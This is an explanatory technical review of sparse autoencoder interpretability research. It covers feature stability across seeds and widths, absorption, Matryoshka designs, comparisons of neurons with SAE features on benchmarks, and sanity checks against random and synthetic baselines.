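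The other 879 features mostly repeated information already in the narrow dictionary, so adding them made its reconstruction worse. Leask and colleagues instead had to swap them in for the corresponding narrow features. Some of the 879 resembled several narrow features at once and seemed to combine them.

Leask and colleagues tested whether the features of wide SAEs are composites by training a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose training data are another SAE's decoder directions. The original SAE had 49,152 features, and the meta-SAE represented each one's decoder direction with about four of its 2,304 units. It decomposed a feature for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a feature's units picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.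 The meta-SAE's units also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar width.

This is good evidence that many decoder directions share readable components, but weaker evidence that the model does not use each feature as a single unit. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, leaving much of the difference between features unexplained. The directions for Einstein and Germany might also overlap only because the two concepts occur in similar text, even if later layers use the Einstein direction as a single unit. Testing this would require interventions on the model.

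### Changing only the random seed

SAEs of the same width can still learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired features across the two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too.

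The two dictionaries had 32,768 features each and shared 42% of them. Dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in no other run. Many of these were interpretable, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single training run leaves out some interpretable features.

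The design of the SAE strongly affects how many features match between dictionaries. Leask and colleagues found close matches for 94% of features in GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size, trained with an L1 penalty. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the effect on GPT-2 with 16,384 features per dictionary. They called a feature stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%.

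| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable design reconstructs the activations least accurately. Within TopK SAEs, allowing more active features also lowers stability. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in Pythia-70M, whose residual stream has 512 dimensions. With 64 active features, about 64% of features were stable across three runs. This fell to 56% with 128 active features and 3% with 256, although most features in the last dictionary rarely or never fired. Absorption is worse in sparser dictionaries, so allowing more active features tends to reduce absorption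 but make features less stable.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that high consistency is achievable, and report 0.80 for TopK SAEs with suitable design choices. This figure is the average similarity between matched features, not the share of features that recur. If 70% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest 0.4, the average would still be about 0.80. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that a large minority of features change from run to run.

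### What the unstable features have in common

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs that differed only in their seeds, and compared what the stable and unstable features contributed. Because unstable features fire less often, the team removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still did much less harm to both the reconstruction of activations and next-token prediction. Descriptions of unstable features also concerned fragments of words more often, and 39% of them contained "substring", compared with 11% for stable features.

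The unstable features from different runs spanned much the same region of activation space, so they were not random noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAE finds this region reliably but that many sets of directions describe it equally well. They reproduced the effect with 100 artificial directions in a 32-dimensional space, 80 spread through the whole space and 20 lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

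This makes seed dependence less of a problem, because someone interested in a model's main concepts can concentrate on the stable features. Finding those features may not require training many SAEs. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six statistics of a single run and ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time.

However, stability doesn't show that a feature is one of the model's own units. Dorrell's argument applies to every run, so SAEs trained with different seeds could all have the same gap in a "starts with S" feature. SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most stable in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, but Chanin and colleagues found absorption in SAEs of this type.

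### A stable dictionary can still give different codes

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) set a stricter standard, calling an SAE nearly identifiable if, given unlimited data, separate training runs produce nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same feature activations on each input, apart from the features' order and sign. They prove that having nearly the same dictionary doesn't guarantee nearly the same activations.

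In the two-neuron example, the dictionary can reconstruct (3, 3) exactly with either the two single-neuron features or the joint feature alone. The L1 penalty determined which was used, but a TopK SAE that allows two active features has no such penalty. Two TopK encoders using the same directions could therefore reconstruct the point equally well while activating different features.

Nelson and colleagues prove that near-identifiability follows under four conditions:

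1. The reconstruction error is low.
2. The data cover the range of activations densely enough.
3. Features that are active together have sufficiently distinct directions.
4. Features occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together.

They then changed the TopK design to meet these conditions more closely, allowing negative activations, penalizing overlapping directions and using an encoder that refines its output over five steps. On artificial data with independently drawn directions, the full version gave almost identical codes in every run. On Pythia-160M, two runs of an ordinary TopK SAE with 40 active features overlapped by the equivalent of about 23 shared features per token. Allowing negative activations raised this to about 31 but slightly worsened the reconstruction. The full version had the lowest reconstruction error, but its runs agreed less than the ordinary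 SAE's.

Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the difficulty of training the more complex encoder. So far, the theory has been more successful at explaining when dictionaries should agree than at getting dictionaries trained on a language model to do so.

### Dominant features and sharding

A dictionary's average quality can hide problems in the features that matter most. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define a feature's dominance on a token as its share of the total activation:

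fᵢ / (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

They ranked features by average dominance in more than 600 SAEs and sampled over 28,000 of the features. For each one, a language model read a description and ranked three passages by how strongly they should activate the feature. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six. The model ordered the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the rest.

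The difference is statistically clear but small, and it depends on the SAE design. Dominant features scored 5.9 points lower in BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the TopK limit across a batch of tokens, and 5.1 points lower in ordinary TopK SAEs. In JumpReLU SAEs they scored 1.1 points higher, which was not significant. The result is a reason to check dominant features separately, but it doesn't show that most of them are polysemantic.

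Dominant features were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

Some of this redundancy is what they call sharding, in which several features write nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. For example, a dictionary might have one feature for colour in some grammatical positions and another for colour in others. Only one fires on any given token, so the code remains sparse and the reconstruction good. In absorption, by contrast, a narrow feature fires in place of a broader one in particular cases.

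Zhang and Wang give an example from a dictionary with about 65,000 features for Pythia-160M. One feature fires on "the", and another fires on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but their encoder directions have a similarity of 0.21. In the sample, the features fired 316 and 57 times, respectively, and fired together only seven times. Zhang and Wang added equal amounts of each decoder direction at positions where both features were off. Each addition made the target word "aim" more likely on most of the 18 prompts, and the overall effects of the two additions had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

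Sharding matters when researchers trace a prediction back to its causes, because the graph will show the feature for "the" but not show that the feature for "whose" does nearly the same thing in other contexts. It is less clear whether the dictionary is wrong to separate them. Both words usually come before a noun, so the model may well detect two different contexts and respond to them in the same way. Neurons can also have different input weights and similar output weights.

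### Training several levels of detail together

Bussmann and colleagues developed Matryoshka SAEs in response to splitting and absorption. Each SAE contains a series of nested dictionaries, and each dictionary must reconstruct the activation on its own. In their Gemma-2-2B experiments, the smallest dictionary used the first 2,048 features, the next used the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss is the sum of the squared errors at every size.

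This removes much of the incentive for absorption. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and a feature for "short" comes later. If the broad feature stayed off on "short", the smallest dictionary would fail to reconstruct the S direction, and the loss would rise. Training therefore favors keeping the broad feature on, so the later feature can add only what is specific to the word.

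With an average of 40 active features, a Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed an average of one feature per letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. In a small model of children's stories, a 300-feature dictionary had a feature for female words. In a 1,000-feature dictionary, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily" because that word had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both a feature for "Lily" and a general female-words feature that still fired on it.

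The Matryoshka SAE had modest drawbacks. It explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. Its automated interpretation scores were similar to those of BatchTopK SAEs. The results support Bussmann and colleagues' conclusion that absorption comes from the usual training objective and is not a fundamental limit of SAEs.

However, much of the evidence on absorption comes from first-letter tasks, where the right answer is easy to define. *Tree SAE* (2026), which describes a later hierarchical design, also uses this kind of task. Matryoshka training doesn't determine which features are right either, since researchers choose the sizes of the nested dictionaries. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that this training doesn't guarantee the same features across runs.

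To reduce seed dependence, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and started a new dictionary from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. This shows that a stable dictionary can be nearly as accurate, but this method requires training several SAEs first.

### When a unique set of units matters

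Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several dictionary widths and choose the one that suits the task. In their tests, the best width for recognising a concept varied between datasets. Paulo and Belrose similarly recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the activations rather than as a complete list of what the model uses.

This is enough when researchers can check a feature's role directly. If subtracting a feature's contribution changes the model's predictions as the feature's description suggests, the result holds for that model even if no other SAE contains the feature. Someone who wants to influence a model's output needs a direction with a reliable effect. Someone looking for hypotheses about an unexpected answer can test each one afterwards. Both broad and narrow features may be useful for these purposes.

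A unique and complete set of features matters for claims about everything in a model. Some researchers hope to list all of a model's features to verify, for example, that it will never lie. Such a check fails if the relevant feature appears only in a wider dictionary or under a different seed. Counting a model's concepts is also unreliable, because the count depends on the chosen dictionary width. Similarly, a claim that a list of features is *the* mechanism behind a behaviour is undermined when another dictionary gives a different list.

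Monitoring a model for a dangerous concept requires features that activate whenever the concept is present, but it doesn't require a unique dictionary. Because absorption can keep a feature inactive on some examples of its concept, inactivity is poor evidence that the concept is absent unless someone has measured how often the feature misses it on labelled examples.

A single model has only one set of neurons, so disagreement between dictionaries doesn't affect them. But neurons matched less closely than features did across the two copies of Bricken and colleagues' small model.

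## Raw neurons and learned features on the same benchmark

If neurons were as easy to interpret as SAE features, researchers could study the model's own units and avoid the disagreements between SAEs. In October 2025, Ye and colleagues tested whether neurons are as interpretable by scoring them on tests designed for SAEs. The tests came from *SAEBench*, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) had used to compare more than 200 SAEs.

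Ye and colleagues worked with five models. One of their two most detailed comparisons is for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, in the middle of the model. They compared the layer's 9,216 MLP neurons with a public transcoder and a public SAE trained on the layer's output. The transcoder and SAE each have 16,384 features, of which roughly 100 are active on an average token.

They scored the neurons in two versions. The first uses all the neurons' activations unchanged. The second keeps only the ten largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, which makes the neurons sparse, like features. As a control, they also scored the neurons of an untrained transformer with random weights.

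### What the tests measure

The automated interpretation score comes from a detection test. A language model uses a unit's written description to predict which of 14 texts activate the unit, and the score is the share of texts it classifies correctly. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced this kind of test in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, partly because it takes much less compute than predicting a unit's activation on every token.

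Sparse probing tests whether a few units are enough to recognise a concept. Researchers take texts with and without the concept, pick the units whose average activations differ most between the two groups, and train a simple classifier on those units alone. The concepts include the language of a text, the topic of a news article and the profession of a person in a biography.

The absorption test uses the first-letter task. For the letter S, for example, it measures how much of the "starts with S" direction comes from units other than the main ones for S, so a lower score is better.

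RAVEL tests whether units separate different facts about the same thing. Researchers copy selected activations from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". Ideally, the model then outputs Japan as the country Paris is in, but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The cause score is how often the intended fact changes, and the isolation score is how often the other facts stay the same.

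Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained to recognise a profession from examples in which profession and gender always go together, so it relies partly on gender. Researchers then remove the 20 units most closely tied to gender and retest the classifier on balanced examples. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained without the bias reaches 90%, the removal has closed half of the gap and the score is 0.5.

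Explained variance is one minus the fraction of variance unexplained, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

### Where each kind of unit leads

| Measure | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Top-10 neurons | Random transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation score | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Sparse probing accuracy | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
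| RAVEL, isolation | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.943 | – |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 | – |
| SCR | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| Explained variance | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |

The SAE does better than the neurons on interpretation, sparse probing, RAVEL isolation and SCR, while the neurons do better on absorption and, when all of them are present, on explained variance. Correcting for the different lengths of the neurons' output weights barely changed the results. Several of these differences are less meaningful than they seem.

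The random transformer had an absorption score of only 0.007, so a score near zero doesn't show that a set of units represents first letters well. Such a score is consistent with the explanation that absorption comes from the sparsity penalty in SAE training.

The methods score similarly on sparse probing. Ye and colleagues describe neurons as comparable to SAEs or slightly better, but the SAE is slightly ahead in their results for this layer and for the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The random transformer scores higher than the top-10 neurons. Ye and colleagues suggest that the classifiers can pick up unintended signals in the datasets. For example, telling French from English may require little more than knowing which tokens are present, and even an untrained model preserves that information.

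The RAVEL isolation scores are high because the edits almost never changed the fact they were meant to change, and an edit that does nothing leaves all the other facts alone too. Larger effects are possible on this test. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), an audit of the benchmark, reports a cause score of 0.68 for an SAE on the residual stream of the same model. An MLP layer's output is only one of many contributions to the residual stream, so changing it probably leaves most of the model's information about Paris in place.

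The SAE's relative lead is largest on SCR, where it scores about four times as high as the neurons. But Ye and colleagues found that SCR scores changed greatly with the number of units removed, and they advise caution. Chanin recommends not using the test. On artificial data with known features, a dictionary containing the true features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs, even though no dictionary could have been better.

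### Are neurons nearly as interpretable?

Ye and colleagues conclude, in the title of their paper, that neurons are "nearly as interpretable" as SAEs. The interpretation score is the most direct evidence for this, but a judge can score well above zero without identifying any active text. Karvonen and colleagues choose ten of the 14 test texts at random, two from those that activate the unit most, and two more by sampling that favors strong activations. If none of the random texts activates the unit, a judge who always predicts "inactive" gets 10 out of 14 right and scores 0.71, the same as the full set of neurons. The comparison is approximate, because neurons fire often enough that some of the random texts probably activate them.

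Measuring each score relative to the random transformer's gives a fairer comparison. In Gemma-2-2B, the SAE scores 0.103 higher than the random transformer. The full set of neurons achieves 30% of that gain, and the top-10 neurons achieve 90%. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding figures are 59% and 94%. "Nearly" therefore describes the top-10 neurons well but the full set poorly, at least in Gemma.

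The top-10 version scores higher because it removes the neurons' weaker activations, which are harder to describe. Each neuron is then active on about one token in 920 on average. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found a similar pattern in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. In the layer they tested, neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features when the test used only the highest activations, but less interpretable when it used the full range.

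The full set of neurons reconstructs the layer perfectly by definition, but it is harder to describe than the SAE features. The top-10 neurons are nearly as easy to describe as the features but explain only 16% of the variance, compared with about 70% for the SAE. In this experiment, the SAE offers a compromise between clear descriptions and a complete account of the layer.

The 16% figure is also somewhat unfair to neurons, because the SAE has about ten times as many active units per token. Keeping more neurons would explain more of the variance. But as Ye and colleagues kept more neurons, sparse probing accuracy improved and the interpretation score fell, so the larger set would be harder to describe.

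Ye and colleagues report a margin of ±0.27 on the SAE's interpretation score, which they describe as two standard errors. They also note that the differences between methods are usually much smaller than the variation across runs and layers. If ±0.27 really were the uncertainty in the average, the test could not distinguish any of the methods from one another, or even a trained model from a random one.

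The average is probably much more precise than ±0.27. That margin looks more like the spread between individual units, some of which are far easier to describe than others. When Chanin repeated the interpretation test on one SAE with different random seeds, the score had a standard deviation of only 0.004. Chanin estimates that a difference between two single runs needs to be at least 0.016 to be reliable. By this rough guide, the SAE's lead of 0.072 over the full set of neurons is real, but its lead of 0.010 over the top-10 neurons could be noise.

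Another limitation is that Ye and colleagues tested only one dictionary width per model. For Gemma, it gave only 1.8 features per neuron, compared with eight in Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretation scores generally rose as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, while absorption became worse in nearly every design. Widening the SAE might therefore increase both its lead over neurons on interpretation and its deficit on absorption.

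### What a human rater found

Ye and colleagues also had a human rater examine 50 randomly chosen units of each kind from the same layer. For each unit, the rater saw the ten texts that activated it most, without knowing where the unit came from. The rater called a unit superficial if it responded to a surface pattern such as the word "now", and conceptual if it responded to something broader, such as recipes or college degrees.

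| Units | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Top-10 neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE features | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder features | 16 | 11 | 23 |

The rater could make sense of 15 of the 50 SAE features and 14 of the 50 neurons. Because the samples are small, each percentage has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true share of interpretable units could be considerably higher for either kind. The transcoder had 27 interpretable features, a larger lead than chance would usually produce, but most of that lead comes from superficial features. The four groups had similar numbers of conceptual units.

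A striking 70% of the SAE features were uninterpretable, whereas raters in Dunefsky and colleagues' blind study found a pattern in 38 of 50. The two studies used different models and layers, and their raters probably applied different standards, so the ratings can't be compared. Here, a single rater, one of the paper's authors, made all the judgements. Showing only the ten strongest texts also favours neurons.

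In a second task, the rater guessed which of the four methods each unit came from, with a 25% chance of being right at random. The rater identified units from the full set of neurons 86% of the time but performed at about chance or worse on the other three kinds. The rater could recognize the neurons by the size and variability of their activations rather than by the concepts they responded to. When the top-10 limit hid this difference, neurons and features looked much alike.

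### Do neurons and features represent the same things?

Ye and colleagues checked whether the scores were similar because the transcoder had just relearned the neurons. They compared each transcoder feature's decoder direction with the output weights of every neuron in the layer and paired the feature with the neuron that had the highest cosine similarity. They called a pair aligned if its similarity was above 0.9 and unaligned if it was below 0.3. One of them read the texts that activated a sample of the pairs and found that over 60% of the aligned pairs matched in meaning, but almost none of the unaligned pairs did.

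Of the 16,384 transcoder features, 527 (3.2%) had a near copy among the neurons, while 66% had no close neuron. Of the neurons, 41% had no close feature. The two methods therefore reach similar scores with largely different units. But the comparison covers only what units write, and it counts every feature equally regardless of how often it fires. Shabalin and Piotrowski later found much more overlap in late layers when they counted activations instead.

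Ye and colleagues offer two explanations for the unaligned features. The optimistic one is that the transcoder has decomposed the neurons' mixed activity into simpler parts, and the pessimistic one is that it has learned features that play no role in the original layer.

The alignment figures can't show whether the autoencoder invented its features. Suppose a feature's output is an equal mixture of the outputs of n neurons, and those outputs are orthogonal and equal in length. The feature's cosine similarity with each neuron is then 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four neurons and 0.29 for twelve. A feature that faithfully combined twelve neurons would therefore fall below the threshold of 0.3 and count as unaligned. The superposition hypothesis predicts such features, so low similarity to every individual neuron is not evidence that a feature was invented.

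Independent work supports the idea that combinations of neurons carry meaning. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) decomposed MLP activations into groups of neurons that work together. The resulting features performed about as well as SAE features on interpretability benchmarks and were better at steering the model's output. The paper also argues that feature splitting in SAEs may reflect how a model adds neurons together to build more specific concepts. These results make decomposition plausible in general, but they don't show that any particular transcoder feature corresponds to a group of neurons the model uses.

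The argument that SAEs create features rather than recover ones the model learned rests mainly on reports that they find interpretable features even in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing.

A further set of ratings suggests that at least some unaligned features are meaningful. The rater found 14 conceptual features among the transcoder features without a close neuron. Ye and colleagues report this as 28%, which implies a group of 50, but their published counts for the group add up to 43. Only nine of 50 neurons without a close feature were interpretable at all, compared with 23 of 50 aligned pairs. The neurons that the transcoder reproduced were easier to understand than the others, possibly because a neuron that responds to one concept already suits the transcoder's training objective, while a polysemantic neuron is better split into several features.

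### What the interpretation score misses

A feature can get a high interpretation score even if it often fails to fire when it should. The texts used to test for activity all come from cases where the feature fired, and the random texts rarely contain the concept. A feature for watermelons could fail to fire on half of all mentions of watermelons and still get a nearly perfect score.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this failure directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on new text similar to the text that already activates it. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 activating passages and asked it to write ten similar ones. The sensitivity score is the fraction of the new passages that activate the feature. They did not give the model a written description of the feature, because if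 a feature did not activate on text matching its description, either the feature or the description could be at fault.

The method depends on the new passages being similar to the features' activating examples. To check this, human raters compared those examples with a mix of new passages that had failed to activate the features, real activating passages, and unrelated passages. They rated 79% of the failed passages "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the real activating passages. The failures therefore came mostly from the features, not from bad writing by the language model.

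Tian and colleagues applied the method to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma-2-2B. Of 1,347 features with an interpretation score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 (about 2%) fired on no more than a fifth. Most features with clear descriptions were therefore also reliable, but the interpretation score was a poor predictor of which ones weren't, since its correlation with sensitivity was only 0.24.

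Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Matryoshka SAEs showed the same decline, even though their nested design reduces absorption, one cause of low sensitivity. Widening a dictionary can therefore make the average feature easier to describe but less sensitive.

These averages exclude features that fired too rarely to supply 15 passages and those that often stopped firing when the passages were shortened. This removed 51% of the sampled features at the smaller width and 79% at the larger one, and nobody knows how sensitive the excluded features are. Tian and colleagues also did not test neurons or transcoders, though they suggest both for future work. This is a significant gap in the comparison, since a top-10 neuron may well not fire on a relevant token just because ten others are more active there.

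The interpretation score also doesn't measure what a unit does to the model's output. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a real SAE, so that each feature kept its activations but wrote another feature's direction. The interpretation score stayed at 0.790 and sparse probing accuracy hardly changed, even though the features now had the wrong effects. The combined RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

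Conversely, a unit can have a clear effect but no clear trigger. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that made the model produce words related to reputation, although the texts that activated it had no simple description. The feature scored only 0.6 on their test. To score such features by their effects, they propose having the model write with and without the feature artificially active, then measuring how much better a judge can recognise the description in the altered text. Similarly, a neuron that the human rater called uninterpretable after reading ten passages might still have an effect that is easy to describe.

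## Tests with known answers and random controls

A feature can have a clear description because of structure in the text rather than anything the model learned. For example, words recur, most words are rare, and code looks different from prose. SAE training favours rare patterns that are easy to encode compactly, so an SAE can find these regularities in any activations that preserve them, whether or not the model uses them.

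A layer with random weights can preserve the sparse structure of its input. Suppose the vector entering a layer is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z is a list of activations, nearly all zero. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is Wx = (WD)z, which has new directions but the same sparse code z. If one entry of z stands for the token "file", an SAE trained on the output can learn a readable feature for "file" even though the layer's weights were never trained.

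Researchers can check how much a good score means by running the same tests on a model or dictionary that has learned little or nothing. They can also create data or models whose correct units they already know.

### Autoencoders on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of three randomised versions of each model. The first version had entirely new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, the second kept the trained token vectors but randomised everything else, and the third was the model before its first training step. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that a token such as "file"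 no longer had a consistent vector.

One study sampled 100 features from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing, a test that uses highlighted tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. A feature can therefore score well even if the language model didn't learn it, though not just any feature does. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones.

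The features still differed between trained and randomised models. Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens, which is zero if the feature fires on a single token and three bits if it fires equally on eight. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as it should if features become more abstract. It was generally lower in randomised models and did not rise in this way. The interpretation score did not reflect this difference because it is higher for single-token features, as it was in Bricken and colleagues' shuffled model.

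Random layers may also create sparse structure that their input lacks. In a toy experiment, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the output of a random two-layer MLP that was given artificial data. The output was fairly easy to encode sparsely even when the input was Gaussian noise. The researchers leave open whether this effect or the structure of the text matters more in transformers.

In an online discussion titled *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several commenters blamed the evaluation method rather than SAEs. One pointed out that the sample features for random models in the paper's appendix all fired on single tokens. Another was not surprised that SAEs might learn "features of the data rather than those of the model". These comments are mostly compatible with the paper, which explicitly does not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models.

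Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B with more of their benchmark's tests. The trained model's SAEs scored only slightly higher than the random model's on interpretation, but much higher on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal. Part of the probing gap comes from the models themselves, since a classifier using the whole residual stream was 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one. Still, the tests that use labelled concepts distinguished the two models better than the written descriptions did.

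Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 got high interpretation scores, but their features did not recur from one seed to the next. Retraining with a new seed can therefore identify some readable features that don't reflect anything the language model learned.

### Synthetic data with 3,200 known directions

Comparisons with untrained models can't show which features of a trained model are correct. To measure that directly, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time, matching the number of directions and the sparsity of the data. They counted a direction as recovered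 if its cosine similarity with some feature's decoder direction was at least 0.8.

In the easier version, every direction was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK found three of the 3,200.

In the more realistic version, some directions appeared on about 6% of samples and others on only three in a million. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

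An SAE can miss so many directions and still reconstruct well because many directions are rarely active. By my calculation from the distribution the researchers used, the most common 8% of directions produce about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% produce about 99%. Missing the rare directions barely increases the squared error, so training does little to make the SAE learn them. A low reconstruction error therefore gives little assurance that the dictionary contains a rare but dangerous concept.

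The test is harsh in that it uses only 100 dimensions. With 20 directions active, the typical false reading on an inactive direction is about 0.45, while an active one reads about 1. Roughly 40 of the 3,180 inactive directions would read above 1 by chance, twice the number that are really active. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, the typical false reading from 20 active directions would be only 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would be harder still because real concepts are correlated, but real models also have more dimensions. The recovery rates therefore shouldn't be read as estimates for language models.

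TopK's success shows that the easier version was solvable. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this success to TopK's strict limit on active features, which reduces the number of alternative solutions available in training. TopK also did best on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated concepts. With 20 active features, the average similarity between a true direction and its closest feature was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others.

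### Freezing part of the autoencoder

For real activations, where nobody knows the true directions, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three that could learn less:

- The **frozen decoder** keeps its random decoder directions throughout training. The encoder still learns when each feature should fire.
- The **frozen encoder** keeps its random encoder directions. Training can change only the activation thresholds and what each feature writes.
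- The **soft-frozen decoder** can adjust its decoder directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

They trained all of these on the same data. If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has learned meaningful features, the fully trained SAE should score much higher than the baselines. In the paper's headline results, the best baseline and the trained SAE scored 0.87 and 0.90 on interpretation, 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing (the RAVEL test).

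These headline figures come from different baselines. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features, about 160 of them active per token. The soft-frozen interpretation score in the table is 0.88, slightly above the headline figure.

| Dictionary | Interpretation | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Causal editing | Explained variance |
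|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 | 0.852 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 | 0.785 |
| Frozen decoder | – | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 | 0.570 |
| Frozen encoder | – | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 | 0.475 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every test. The soft-frozen decoder performs about as well as the trained SAE on interpretation and editing but much worse on probing, especially with five features. The frozen decoder is close to the trained SAE on probing with one feature but much worse at editing. About 30% of the frozen encoder's features score above 0.7 on interpretation, which is surprisingly many for random encoder directions but far from the trained SAE's average.

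Korznikov and colleagues also compared each frozen version with its trained counterpart at three places in two models, using three seeds each. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing, and 20 of 30 on editing. The claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is therefore too strong, although the gaps are often small.

Each editing score averages RAVEL's cause and isolation scores, so an edit that does nothing gets about 0.5, and gains should be measured from there rather than from zero. The frozen decoder scored 0.554, so its gain was only a quarter of the trained SAE's. At the other two places, every score was between 0.48 and 0.53. Even the trained SAEs barely changed the intended facts there, so the comparison is not very informative.

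Only the soft-frozen decoder edits as well as the trained SAE in layer 12, and it has considerable freedom. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. Suppose a decoder direction starts as w and would reconstruct the activations better if it pointed along a concept direction f, at right angles to w. Training can move it to

0.8w + 0.6f

which has length one and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a strong alignment. In the first-letter experiments, a decoder direction with a similarity of only 0.12 to the "starts with S" probe was enough to carry that information. The soft-frozen SAE's encoder is also completely free to learn.

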